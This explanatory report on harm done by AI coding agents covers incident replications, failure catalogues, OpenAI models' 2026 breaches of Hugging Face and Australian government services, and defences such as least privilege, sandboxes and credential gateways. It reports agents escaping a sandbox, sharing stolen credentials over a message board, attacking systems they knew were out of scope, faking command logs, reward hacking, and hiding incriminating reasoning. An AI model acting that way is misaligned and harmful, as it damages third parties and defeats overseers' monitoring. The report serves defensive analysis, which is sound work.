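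The paper also reports that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of the 108 replications. In the main runs, at least one of the five models caused harm in 57 of them (53%). The researchers reached 89% by continuing to work on the other 51. Older or weaker models made the reported mistake in 23 of those, including the cryptocurrency transfer, which current models got right. Another 16 reproduced the harm after changes such as giving the agent more turns or restoring a detail of the original product. The 89% is a fair measure of how many reports describe something a model could do, but it overstates how many of the mistakes current models still make.

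Kiro's deletion of an environment, reported by the Financial Times, is among the incidents that did not recur in testing. GPT-5.6-luna never deleted the environment in 30 extra sessions of one version, and no model did so in another version, set in a simulated cloud service. These results do not disprove the report. Public accounts quote the decision to delete and recreate the environment but include little detail about the preceding conversation and tool outputs, which may have made deletion look reasonable.

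Differences between the replicated situations explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between the five models explained only 2%. Nearly every agent failed one replication, in which a Mac has moved documents to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and left empty placeholders behind. The agent is asked to reorganise the documents. It copies the placeholders, checks that the copies match, and deletes the originals. The check passes because the placeholders and the copies are both empty. GPT-5.6-luna destroyed the documents in 28 of 30 extra sessions, and Codex CLI and Claude Code did so in all three of theirs.

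Newer models may avoid some of these mistakes. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did not make five of the mistakes that at least four of the other five models made, including the one with the placeholders. On the 63 replications it could complete, it caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15% to 35% for the other models. The researchers did not test the strongest current models, such as Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

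The individual replications are less reliable than the totals. When a different model rebuilt 11 incidents without seeing the first versions, the share of sessions with harm was almost the same (11 of 30 and 11 of 33). But the two versions matched on whether the mistake recurred in only six of the 11 incidents.

### Warnings that name the danger

To find out why agents caused harm, the researchers took the 7 to 11 replications that each model failed most often and changed one thing at a time. Some changes added a note after every tool output. For Replit, the most detailed note stated that the tests delete the production database.

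| Change | Sessions with harm, from the best model to the worst |
|---|---|
| No change | 85–98% |
| Note of the same length that does not mention the hazard | 83–98% |
| Note that states the hazard | 58–82% |
| Note that states the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |
| User repeats the rule | 67–80% |
| A safe method is available | 67–100% |
| The task names the safe method | 17–60% |

The note that described the hazard and its consequence reduced harm for all five models. It worked best for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. The neutral note had almost no effect, so the interruption alone does not explain the reduction. Repeating the rule did not prevent most of the harm. That makes sense in a case like Replit's, where an agent can know that it must not change production data without realising that the test command will do so.

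The rows are not strictly comparable because they cover different incidents. The researchers could repeat a rule only in replications that had one, and could offer a safe method only where one existed. The samples were also small, with three to five sessions for each combination of replication and change.

The transcripts suggest that agents often had information that revealed the danger but did not make the connection. A model that reviewed 164 harmful sessions by Sonnet and Gemini found that a tool output had revealed the hazard before the harmful step in 64 of them. The agent did not name the danger in its own text before acting in any of the 164 sessions.

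In a different test with more mixed results, the researchers stopped 208 harmful sessions just before the first harmful step and had the same model choose that step again, with and without small edits. In 53 sessions the agent had evidently not seen the hazard, since a warning placed either early or late at least halved the harm. In 63, removing the request for the step or the pressure to take it had the same effect. But in 42 sessions, 37 of them with DeepSeek or Gemini, the agent kept taking the harmful step even with a warning directly in front of it.

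Someone has to know about a hazard before writing a warning about it. A developer who knows that the tests erase the production database would do better to run the tests on another database than to attach a warning to every tool output. Warnings make more sense for dangers that a toolmaker can foresee but a user can't remove. Railway, for instance, could warn that a volume is in use by a live service and that deleting it will destroy the data.

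The researchers also tested defences taken from the incident reports or from the companies' later fixes. With checks in the tools themselves, such as separate credentials for production or limits on spending, 2% to 5% of sessions ended in harm. When a simulated user had to approve the agent's actions, none of the 135 sessions ended in harm, but GPT-5.6-luna finished only seven of its 27 tasks. The simulated user also approved only what the task called for. If the Replit agent had asked a real developer for permission to run the tests, the developer would probably have agreed, because the request doesn't mention the production database.

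### Why reports do not give a failure rate

Al Hasan and Biswas started from complaints that developers file about their tools. These include many losses too small for the news, whereas ROGUE-AI starts from incidents that attracted attention. Of the 547 confirmed failures, they rated 150 critical, meaning immediate and irreversible harm, and 176 high, meaning damage that took extensive manual work to repair. In one critical case, an agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code during an eight-hour session and added 555 lines that did not work. The developer reported that this compromised 23 days of work.

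The study could give a failure more than one label. The agent broke a limit the user had set in 221 cases, destroyed data, code or system files without authorisation in 134, and bypassed an access control in 100. The label for destructive operations covers both unrequested deletions and deletions of the wrong object, so the study can't show how common wrong targets are.

Reported failures were most often severe when the agent's task required it to change things. Severity was high or critical in 65.1% of failures during bug fixing and 68.4% of those during setup and configuration. For optimisation and documentation, more than half were of medium or lower severity.

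These percentages are shares of reported failures, not failure rates, because an issue tracker does not record the tasks that went well. If developers use agents ten times as often to fix bugs as to write documentation, ten times as many reports about bug fixes would mean the same failure rate. Developers are also more likely to report a lost database than a badly worded comment, which makes failures look more severe overall than they are.

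Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge this among the study's limits, but some of their conclusions go further than the data allow. They write that "autonomous agents rarely fail safely" because nearly 60% of the incidents were high or critical in severity. But the study included only confirmed safety failures, which excluded most safe outcomes, such as an agent stopping to ask for help. They also conclude that the risk of catastrophe grows with an agent's autonomy. That may be true, but showing it would require comparing agents with more and less autonomy on the same tasks.

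The same difficulty affects catalogues of incidents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compiles 487 records of events disclosed from 2022 to 2026. Of the 336 in which a generative AI system itself took the action, 81 (24%) involved real harm. That share rises to 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records, because some of those sites mainly publish weaknesses that researchers have demonstrated. The share is 54% for fully autonomous systems and 8% for systems that need a person's approval. But the registry contains hardly any accidents or real attacks involving systems that need approval, so the gap may reflect which events people disclose.

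The choice of what to include also affects how important attackers seem. The registry has 92 records of attacks or attempted attacks that did real harm and 87 of failures that did real harm without an attacker. In ROGUE-AI's collection, 62 of the 72 incidents with real-world harm had no attacker. ROGUE-AI includes only incidents in which the agent's own decision caused the harm. It leaves out agents that did what a malicious owner wanted and counts campaigns described in threat reports separately. The registry also includes attacks on AI systems and cases in which a person acted on what a model wrote. Neither collection can show whether an agent is more likely to lose a company's data by mistake or because of an attacker.

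## Agents that enter other organisations' systems

A coding agent can also harm organisations that, unlike SaaStr and PocketOS, never chose to use one. In June and July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into systems belonging to Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, and to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

A user can't give permission on someone else's behalf. The owner of the web shop can authorise an agent to attack the shop's own login page as a test, but not the login page of the bank that handles its payments. For such cases Qu and colleagues' formula needs a second set of authorised actions. An action on another organisation's system is in scope only if

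*a* ∈ *A*<sub>user</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>owner</sub>

*A*<sub>user</sub> is the set of actions the user has authorised, and *A*<sub>owner</sub> is the set the system's owner allows. Most owners allow strangers to read their public web pages. A password accidentally left online makes more actions possible but doesn't add any to *A*<sub>owner</sub>.

### Hugging Face, July 2026

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model could write exploits. In each task, the agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block such work so the scores would reflect the models' full ability. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access, but they could install software packages through an internal service.

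METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with the safety group Redwood Research, describes what the agents did next. Their instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks can't be solved that way, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They found they could leave each other messages on the package service, and about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

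According to OpenAI's technical report, agents reached the internet on 8 July through a previously unknown flaw in the package service. They found credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed online and combined these with flaws in Hugging Face's own systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of its production server processes, took production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied rows from a private dataset into a public one.

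The agents also affected other organisations' users. In its first public account and later updates, OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents had used four accounts on four other services, two of them to store data or relay traffic. The agents also took over an application run by a customer of the cloud company Modal.

Hugging Face detected the attack, cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July. Willison notes that Hugging Face did not yet know which model was responsible. The company's analysis counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days, and it had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had carried out the attack, according to The Decoder.

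OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the breach had affected its data. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its own research systems led OpenAI to investigate. On 20 July it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and told Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them. OpenAI announced the next day that its models were involved.

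OpenAI had missed several chances to stop the agents. In May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' traffic crashed the package service, and investigators found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI blocked the routes it had found and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. A day later the agents got out through a different flaw. According to the technical report, the leaders responsible for incident response had not understood the importance of the messages.

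In late July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its announcement. Fortune (2026) reported that security researchers and executives were pressing OpenAI to disclose more. OpenAI later published a technical report, after it had stopped using the research model and removed the package service from its test environment.

Two members of the US Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July and cited the breach as an example. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains that the bill would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models if the government orders it, and that its reporting requirement exempts incidents that happen during structured testing.

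### Australian government websites, June 2026

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an experimental internal model to find out how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria. The model was supposed to use published statistics, but it had trouble finding them and broke into the Medicare statistics service to look for them. *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces most of the company's later statement.

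OpenAI's review found that its models had also collected data from three other public bodies.

| Organisation | What the models reached | Whether it was open to the public |
|---|---|---|
| Services Australia | Internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics | Partly, but the models entered a non-public part of the service, ran commands and wrote files |
| Victorian Department of Health | Survey statistics and report settings | Unclear, because the models used an access key that was exposed online |
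| New South Wales crime statistics bureau | Settings, logs and other technical data behind a crime map | The map is public and supplies credentials to visitors' browsers |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | Aggregate statistics | Apparently yes |

OpenAI says its models did not access any individual's medical or crime records at these bodies. The crime map is the hardest case to classify. The bureau gives every visitor's browser the credentials it needs, so using them may be within *A*<sub>owner</sub>, but the bureau probably didn't intend visitors to read its logs. At the Institute of Health and Welfare, the models also tried to get past access controls and failed. Qu and colleagues' formula covers only actions that change something or read something sensitive, so it could miss a failed break-in. It would make sense to count attempts on other people's systems as well.

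### Twelve weeks before the warning

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The model entered the Medicare service at around 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time (18 June in California). OpenAI noticed only after the Hugging Face breach, when it reviewed its earlier training and tests. Its security team had documented the incident by 12 August.

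OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, using an address meant for security tips from the public. Staff saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

| | Hugging Face | Services Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Models gained access | 11 July | 19 June |
| OpenAI connected its models to the incident | 20 July | By 12 August |
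| OpenAI told the organisation | 20 July | 10 September |
| First public disclosure | 16 July, by Hugging Face | 24 September, by the prime minister |

OpenAI told Services Australia about the access 83 days after it happened and at least 29 days after documenting it. It told Hugging Face on the day it made the connection, but Hugging Face already knew about the attack and had contained it. Services Australia depended on OpenAI for the warning, and for at least 29 days OpenAI had a record of a way into a government service that the agency didn't know about.

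The email was also wrong, or at least incomplete. It said OpenAI's review had found no evidence of access to credentials, but the company's public statement later that month listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between. Even so, an agency that relied on the email would have had less reason to replace its passwords and keys.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in New York. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, was helping with a forensic investigation, according to *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026). *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Albanese called the situation "unacceptable" and criticised the delay and the use of a general mailbox. He ordered an urgent review and sought advice on whether to refer the matter to the federal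 police.

OpenAI apologised for the access and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Albanese then said OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026). When OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October, the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026).

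### Why the agents did it

In its first account of the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving ExploitGym and said they broke in to get the answers. In its technical report, OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and attributes it to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. Some evidence supports impossible tasks as a cause. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

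METR agrees that impossible tasks started the cheating but disagrees about the motive for the attack. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents worked out how to calculate the flags without exploiting anything. They didn't submit these flags because they believed an automated grader would read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. By METR's account, they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the grader worked. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the calculated flags and passed.

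On either account, the ExploitGym agents did not simply misunderstand their task. They had an explicit limit, and METR reports that they acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope. By contrast, the agents that deleted .env.old may not have realised that the user needed it. Of the 533 ExploitGym agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined it. METR attributes this to a general inclination to help other agents and a belief that the research into cheating would be useful.

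Training had probably strengthened the habit. OpenAI found cases where a model earned a reward for getting around the intended limits of a task. In one, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it broke into where the original was stored and copied it. Probing of this kind became more common during one of the research model's training runs.

METR's investigators had only six days at OpenAI, which could redact non-public information from their report. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack, to analyse the transcripts, and could not rule out that it had misled them. Their findings about the transcripts seem to conflict with OpenAI's. METR found that agents had faked part of the record of their commands, apparently as small tests, in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected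 the logs its graders and monitors see.

### What containment could have prevented

The Hugging Face breach required both a sandbox that agents could escape and agents that would attack another company once outside. A sandbox with no way out would have protected Hugging Face whatever the agents were trying to do. An agent that kept to its instructions could have had full internet access without breaking into anything.

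Poor containment was less of a factor in the Australian case, because the model needed statistics from public websites and OpenAI could not simply keep it away from all outside information. The barrier it crossed belonged to Services Australia. OpenAI could have looked for signs that the model was attacking a website rather than reading it, but the company noticed nothing for almost two months. Coker quotes Ax Sharma of the security company Manifold Security, who considered the slow detection the main lesson.

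OpenAI stresses that the safeguards it uses in its products were not in place in either incident. After the Hugging Face breach, it built a test of how readily models attack out-of-scope infrastructure during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, adding the harness and standing instructions from Codex reduced this tendency to less than 1% of its original level. The result suggests that customers face a much lower risk, but the safeguards could not protect Hugging Face because OpenAI was deliberately testing models without them.

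Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said instead that no single company working in secret would solve AI safety, and that every defender should have broad access to AI.

### GPT-6 Astra's zero

At Astra's launch, OpenAI reported a test informed by the Hugging Face breach. It measures whether a model goes beyond its intended scope when its task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. The results table lists the test as "ExploitGym honeypot". A honeypot is a decoy system that attracts intruders, so the agents probably had a decoy within reach.

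The launch announcement doesn't give the number of runs, and it mentions a lack of safeguards only for Sol. If Astra ran with safeguards, they could explain much of the difference, since OpenAI's experiments show how much a harness and instructions can affect results.

If the conditions were the same, even a small sample would show that Astra behaves differently from Sol in this situation. A model that went out of scope in 48% of runs, as Sol did, would have about a 1 in 700 chance of staying within scope in ten independent runs.

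A much larger sample is needed to show that violations are rare enough. If a model oversteps with probability *p* in each run, the chance of seeing no violation in *n* independent runs is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The usual upper limit on *p* is the value that makes this chance 5%, roughly 3/*n*. The table gives this limit for three possible sample sizes, including one run of each unsolved ExploitGym task (198) and one run of every task (898). The last column applies the limit to 20,000 agents, because the July experiments launched tens of thousands.

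| Runs without a violation | Upper limit on the true rate | Violations at that rate among 20,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | About 1,160 |
| 198 | 1.5% | About 300 |
| 898 | 0.33% | About 67 |

Even a few violations could matter if agents can communicate. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials and posted them to the message board. Hundreds of agents joined the attack the next day.

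The calculation also assumes that the model will face situations like those in the test. OpenAI designed the test around an attack it had already seen. A model that has learned to leave a decoy alone during a hacking exercise may still break into a statistics website when it can't find a number. A model might also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested. Its written reasoning could reveal this, but OpenAI found that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol does and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

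In broader tests, Astra still misbehaved, but less often than Sol. It misbehaved in 2.4% of cases on OpenAI's internal computer-use safety benchmark, compared with 22.0% for Sol. In a simulation using more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

A good result for one model also doesn't carry over to the next version. On 28 September, less than four weeks after Astra's launch, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

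## Limiting an agent through permissions, credentials and isolation

GPT-6 Astra's clean score on the decoy test describes how the model behaved in that test, whereas a limit enforced outside the model works however the model behaves. An agent told to leave the production database alone has to remember the instruction and recognise when a command would violate it. If the database rejects the agent's login, the command fails even if the agent does neither.

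An agent's effective permissions, *P*, are all the actions it can take with its tools, credentials and network access. Let *A* again be the set of authorised actions, listed with their targets. An out-of-scope action can succeed only if it is in *P* ∖ *A*, the actions the agent can take but is not authorised to take. The limits block any useful work in *A* ∖ *P*, the authorised actions the agent cannot take. Ideal permissions would leave both sets empty, but narrowing *P* to shrink *P* ∖ *A* often enlarges *A* ∖ *P*.

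### Thirty limits that failed

Users often can't tell an enforced limit from a request. In *Losing and Reclaiming Control*, Yan (2026) compared the limits people relied on with what the software enforced. Yan searched public problem reports about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI and reconstructed 30 episodes in detail.

| What went wrong | Episodes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A control worked as built, but the user couldn't see what it covered | 17 | Safety rules loaded only when the agent used one particular tool |
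| The user treated a written instruction as an enforced limit | 5 | An agent told to show a list first deleted thousands of current notes |
| The user didn't know the agent or tool could do something | 5 | The user's sign-in email address ended up in ten commits |
| An enforced control failed | 3 | An agent deleted a branch despite a rule against it |

In the last example, a Gemini CLI user had written rules that prohibited dangerous commands, and the program listed 14 of these rules as active. The agent still deleted a project branch twice, because the program had loaded the rules but did not apply them to shell commands. Another contributor reproduced the fault.

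A Claude Code user kept safety rules in the project's subfolders, as the documentation allowed. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with its file-reading tool, but in automatic mode it was instructed to prefer shell commands. One of those commands corrupted a file. By the time the user noticed, days later, the corruption had reached the backups, so restoring the file brought it back. Yan classes this as a control with unclear coverage. The rules were also only text for the model to read, so the agent might not have followed them even if they had loaded.

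In 16 of the 30 episodes, the user noticed only after the damage had occurred. In three, the software instead blocked something the user had clearly authorised. Some Codex users had chosen full access, but a hidden per-task setting overrode it.

Yan selected well-documented cases and was the only person to classify them, so the counts don't show how common each failure is. But they suggest that more reliable controls would fix only some of the problems. Users also need to know which part of the software enforces a limit and which actions the limit covers.

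### Least privilege and the confused deputy

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the principle of least privilege, which is that every program and user should have only the privileges needed for the job. The principle's main purpose is to limit the damage from an accident or error, so it applies to a well-meaning agent as much as to a hostile one.

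Two of their other principles explain the Gemini CLI failure. One is to check every access to every object, which the program did not do for shell commands. The other is to refuse access by default and list what is allowed. A mistake in such a list usually blocks something legitimate, and somebody complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions allows something dangerous, which nobody may notice.

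Lists of forbidden commands are also easy to bypass, because there are many ways to delete a file. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026), a survey of 39 papers, describes a test of 1,709 such lists from GitHub. Between 69.0% and 98.6% were vulnerable, depending on the type of bypass.

A program can also cause harm by using its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a "nearly true" case at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. A compiler had permission to write in its own folder so that it could keep usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same folder. A user ran the compiler and named the billing file as the destination for its debugging output. The user had no right to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite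 it.

The compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy's solution is a capability, an unforgeable reference that identifies a file and gives permission to use it. The user would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and could not supply one for the billing file.

A coding agent can be a confused deputy too. Suppose the web shop's staff share an agent that can change the production database. If a trainee without production access asks the agent to alter an order, the database accepts the change because it checks only the agent's login. Prompt injection can exploit the same weakness by using a stranger's text to direct an agent that holds the developer's credentials.

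Capabilities would also help prevent a program from acting on the wrong target. If the rehearsal script had received an open connection to staging and no other access, it could not have deleted the shop's real orders.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, proved that no general method can work out in advance what a program will do. A company therefore cannot rely on such a method instead of restricting what the program can reach.

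The theorem concerns sets of numbers that a program can list one by one. Let *C* be a class containing some of these sets but not all of them, and number all possible programs. Then no procedure can take an arbitrary program number *n* and always decide correctly whether *n* belongs to

θ<sub>*C*</sub> = {*n* : the set listed by program *n* is in *C*}

No procedure can decide for every program whether its output has a given property, unless every program's output has that property or none does.

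To sketch the argument informally, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever delete the web shop's orders table. For any calculation that doesn't touch the database, someone could write a program that runs the calculation and then deletes the table. This program deletes the table only if the calculation finishes. The checker could therefore tell whether any given calculation will ever finish, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that this is impossible in general.

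The theorem rules out only a method that is right about every program. Rice notes that special methods exist for particular cases. A checker can still be useful even if it sometimes answers "don't know" or rejects harmless programs. The theorem also has no bearing on how often a model writes harmful code.

A sandbox avoids the problem because it doesn't have to predict what a program will do. When a program tries to connect to the production database, the sandbox checks the request against a list and refuses it. If the sandbox has no route to production, no program inside it can delete the production orders. Since this is true of every program in the sandbox, the theorem doesn't apply, because it doesn't cover properties that all programs share.

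That guarantee depends on the sandbox having no flaws. The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw in a package service. Rashidi describes another flaw, since fixed, in runc, a program that many sandboxes are built on. Containers are a common type of sandbox, and the flaw let a specially made one reach the files of the machine it ran on.

### Eighteen rights too many

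Suppose the web shop has five resources: a staging database, a production database, product photos, web addresses and backups. A token can allow four operations on each one: reading it, changing its contents, deleting it and managing who has access. The agent is to rehearse the repair of the false order totals on staging, so it needs only to read and change the staging database. The developer gives it a token that allows everything:

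|*P*| = 5 × 4 = 20, |*A*| = 2, |*P* ∖ *A*| = 18

The developer could narrow the token by operation, by resource or by both.

| What the token allows | Rights | Excess rights | Could the script empty the production orders table? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All operations on all resources | 20 | 18 | Yes |
| Reading and changing all resources | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| All operations on the staging database | 4 | 2 | No |
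| Reading and changing the staging database | 2 | 0 | No |

The second token can't delete a database, but it can still empty a table, because that only changes the database's contents, so the real orders are at risk. The third token could delete the staging database, but the developer could rebuild it. The number of excess rights is therefore a poor measure of a token's blast radius, the damage it could do. One excess right, to delete volumes, was enough to wipe out PocketOS's production database.

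After the rehearsal, the agent has to repair the real orders. The developer can give it a second token that only lets it read and change the production database. A mistake could still ruin the orders, because any token that allows the repair also allows some bad changes. But this token doesn't give the agent access to the backups, so the shop could restore the orders from them.

Saltzer and Schroeder call this separation of privilege. If two people or programs hold separate keys, no single accident or deception can cause the loss. The shop should therefore keep the backup credentials where the agent can't read them. It also needs to keep old versions, because in Yan's case the corrupted file reached the backups without anyone misusing a credential.

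Finding the smallest set of rights is harder for a real task than for this one. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that removes one of the permissions requested by a project's rule files, then reruns the task in a restricted sandbox. If the result still passes its tests, the program treats that permission as unnecessary for the task. This method could miss a permission that the agent needs only when something goes wrong.

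Sometimes there is no single smallest set of permissions that lets an agent do its task. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, gives the example of an agent that needs to read basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. One permission that suffices covers 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. Another is read-only but covers 565 operations in 27 services. Neither covers all the operations in the other, so the safer choice depends on whether the owner is more worried about leaks or about damage.

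Xu generated tasks from the companies' published permission tables and found this problem in about 30% to 33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services. The figure for Google was 3.2%. The generated tasks may not be typical of what agents do.

Microsoft's risk ratings don't always help in choosing between permissions. For one Microsoft Graph task, either of two permissions would be enough, and both have the same rating, although one gives access to 355 functions and the other to 11.

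### What isolation stops and what it blocks

Each way of limiting an agent prevents some kinds of harm and gets in the way of some legitimate work.

| Limit | What it can stop | Useful work it can block |
|---|---|---|
| File isolation | Changes to other projects and system files, and reading of hidden files | Installing tools in shared folders |
| Network isolation | Contact with production or strangers' systems, and sending secrets to them | Downloading packages and reading documentation |
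| Process isolation | Taking administrator rights or interfering with other programs | Installing system software |
| Short-lived credentials | Use of an old key that the agent finds | Jobs that outlast the credential |
| Separate identity for the agent | Use of everything the developer can reach | Tasks that need the developer's own access |

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much the first three hinder agents. They gave 12 agents, each a model paired with a harness, three attempts at each of 89 command-line tasks. In one condition the agents had full control of the machine, and in another they lost only their administrator rights. In the strictest condition they had no administrator rights, could contact only approved sites and could change files in only a few folders.

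Under the strictest limits, every agent succeeded less often and cost more per task. Success rates fell by between 7.1 percentage points (Grok 4.5) and 18.3 (Claude Sonnet 5), and costs rose by between 16% (GPT-5.6 Luna) and 167% (Grok 4.5).

Seven tasks required something that the limits prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Removing administrator rights alone lowered it to 66.9%, and adding the network and file limits lowered it by only another 1.8 percentage points.

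The losses were also predictable. The benchmark comes with a working solution for each task, and 50 of these solutions still worked under the strictest limits. The agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8% on those 50 tasks, compared with a fall from 70.3% to 54.5% on the 32 tasks that needed a new solution. A company could therefore test its usual procedures in the restricted environment before deploying an agent there, to see which ones the limits interfere with.

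The agents rarely gave up when the limits stopped them. In attempts where the network limit blocked at least one request, it blocked 10.5 on average. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that the extra cost came almost entirely from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't download it. Nobody had told the agents about the limits, so they discovered them through error messages. A list of the available sites and folders might have saved some of this effort, but the researchers did not test that.

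The study measured the drawbacks of the limits but not how much harm they prevented. Even the strictest condition let the agents read files almost everywhere, so the web shop's agent could still have found the deployment key in the settings file. To prevent that, the sandbox has to hide the file as well as protect it from changes.

Some sandboxes can also undo an agent's work. Rashidi describes a design that groups actions so it can reverse them together. In its developers' own tests, every reversal succeeded. But such a system can't take back an email or a deletion request that has already reached another company.

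### Expiring keys and separate identities

The deployment key that the web shop's agent found on Friday night worked because it had no expiry date. If the shop had issued a new key for each release and cancelled it afterwards, the key the agent found would no longer have worked. Rashidi describes PORTICO, a system that gives an agent a token for one part of a task and withdraws it when that part ends.

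Expiry doesn't protect against mistakes made while a key is valid. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, far shorter than the lifetime of any practical token. Short-lived keys also require a service to issue them, and that service has to check whether each request is justified.

One way to limit an agent is to keep keys off its machine. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway, a program on a separate machine that receives the agent's tool calls and checks them against rules the agent can neither read nor change. The agent refers to a key by name, and the gateway supplies the key only after approving the call.

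The gateway also addresses the confused deputy problem. The agent's software has its own identity, which never stands for a user. Each user signs every message with a secret key, and the gateway checks the agent's calls against the rights of the user who sent the latest verified message. If a trainee asks the shop's agent to alter an order, the agent can do only what a trainee is allowed to do, even if the trainee claims that the owner approved the change.

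Kodathala tried eight attacks on 15 models. Refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100% among the models that completed the evaluation, but none of the attacks succeeded with the gateway in place. In a separate banking test, the gateway blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, but it also blocked one legitimate payment to a new recipient. These are the developer's own tests of the system, with rules written for it.

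The gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. When Kodathala left the agents' built-in tools switched on, the model used those instead and never contacted the gateway. The system also doesn't stop an agent from doing something destructive that its owner is authorised to do. In the Kiro incident, the agent reportedly had the same permissions as staff. A separate identity with the same rights would have made its actions easier to trace but would not have prevented the deletion.

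### Six patterns of excess authority

Security teams usually track flaws in software products by their numbers in CVE, a public catalogue. Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue in *The Vulnerability With No CVE* that this practice misses a common problem with coding agents, in which every product may work as documented while the combination of settings, tools and credentials lets the agent do far more than its task requires. The authors work for Bluebear Security, which sells protection for coding agents.

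In one reported case, a team of three developers had turned off approval for their agents' individual commands. Their computers also held credentials for production databases. During debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. The developers had just created these as temporary tables, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm. But no control distinguished temporary tables from ones that customers depended on.

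Salomon and colleagues recommend recording such a setup as a vulnerability even if nothing has gone wrong. They list six patterns, shown here with invented examples from the web shop.

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Unsafe configuration | The agent works without approvals although it can reach production |
| Unreviewed additions | A developer installs a plugin that nobody has checked |
| Connectors with too much authority | A connection meant for reading orders can also delete them |
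| Uncontrolled access to credentials | The agent can read the deployment key |
| Unobserved actions | The agent changes data through a service that keeps no record of who did it |
| No boundary between environments | A routine test session can reach the live shop |

The authors recommend that the team in their example give agents read-only access to production by default, grant extra rights temporarily when a task needs them, and require further authorisation before an agent changes the structure of a production database. The team should then test that the dangerous action fails or requires approval, because even if the agents have stopped deleting tables, the same access could lead to a different mistake in the next task.

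The position paper's only evidence is one confidential case that outsiders can't check. It doesn't show how common the six patterns are, and the authors acknowledge that the patterns overlap. PocketOS fits at least two of them: uncontrolled access to credentials and no boundary between environments. The list is most useful for checking a particular setup before an agent starts work.

### Training agents to use less authority

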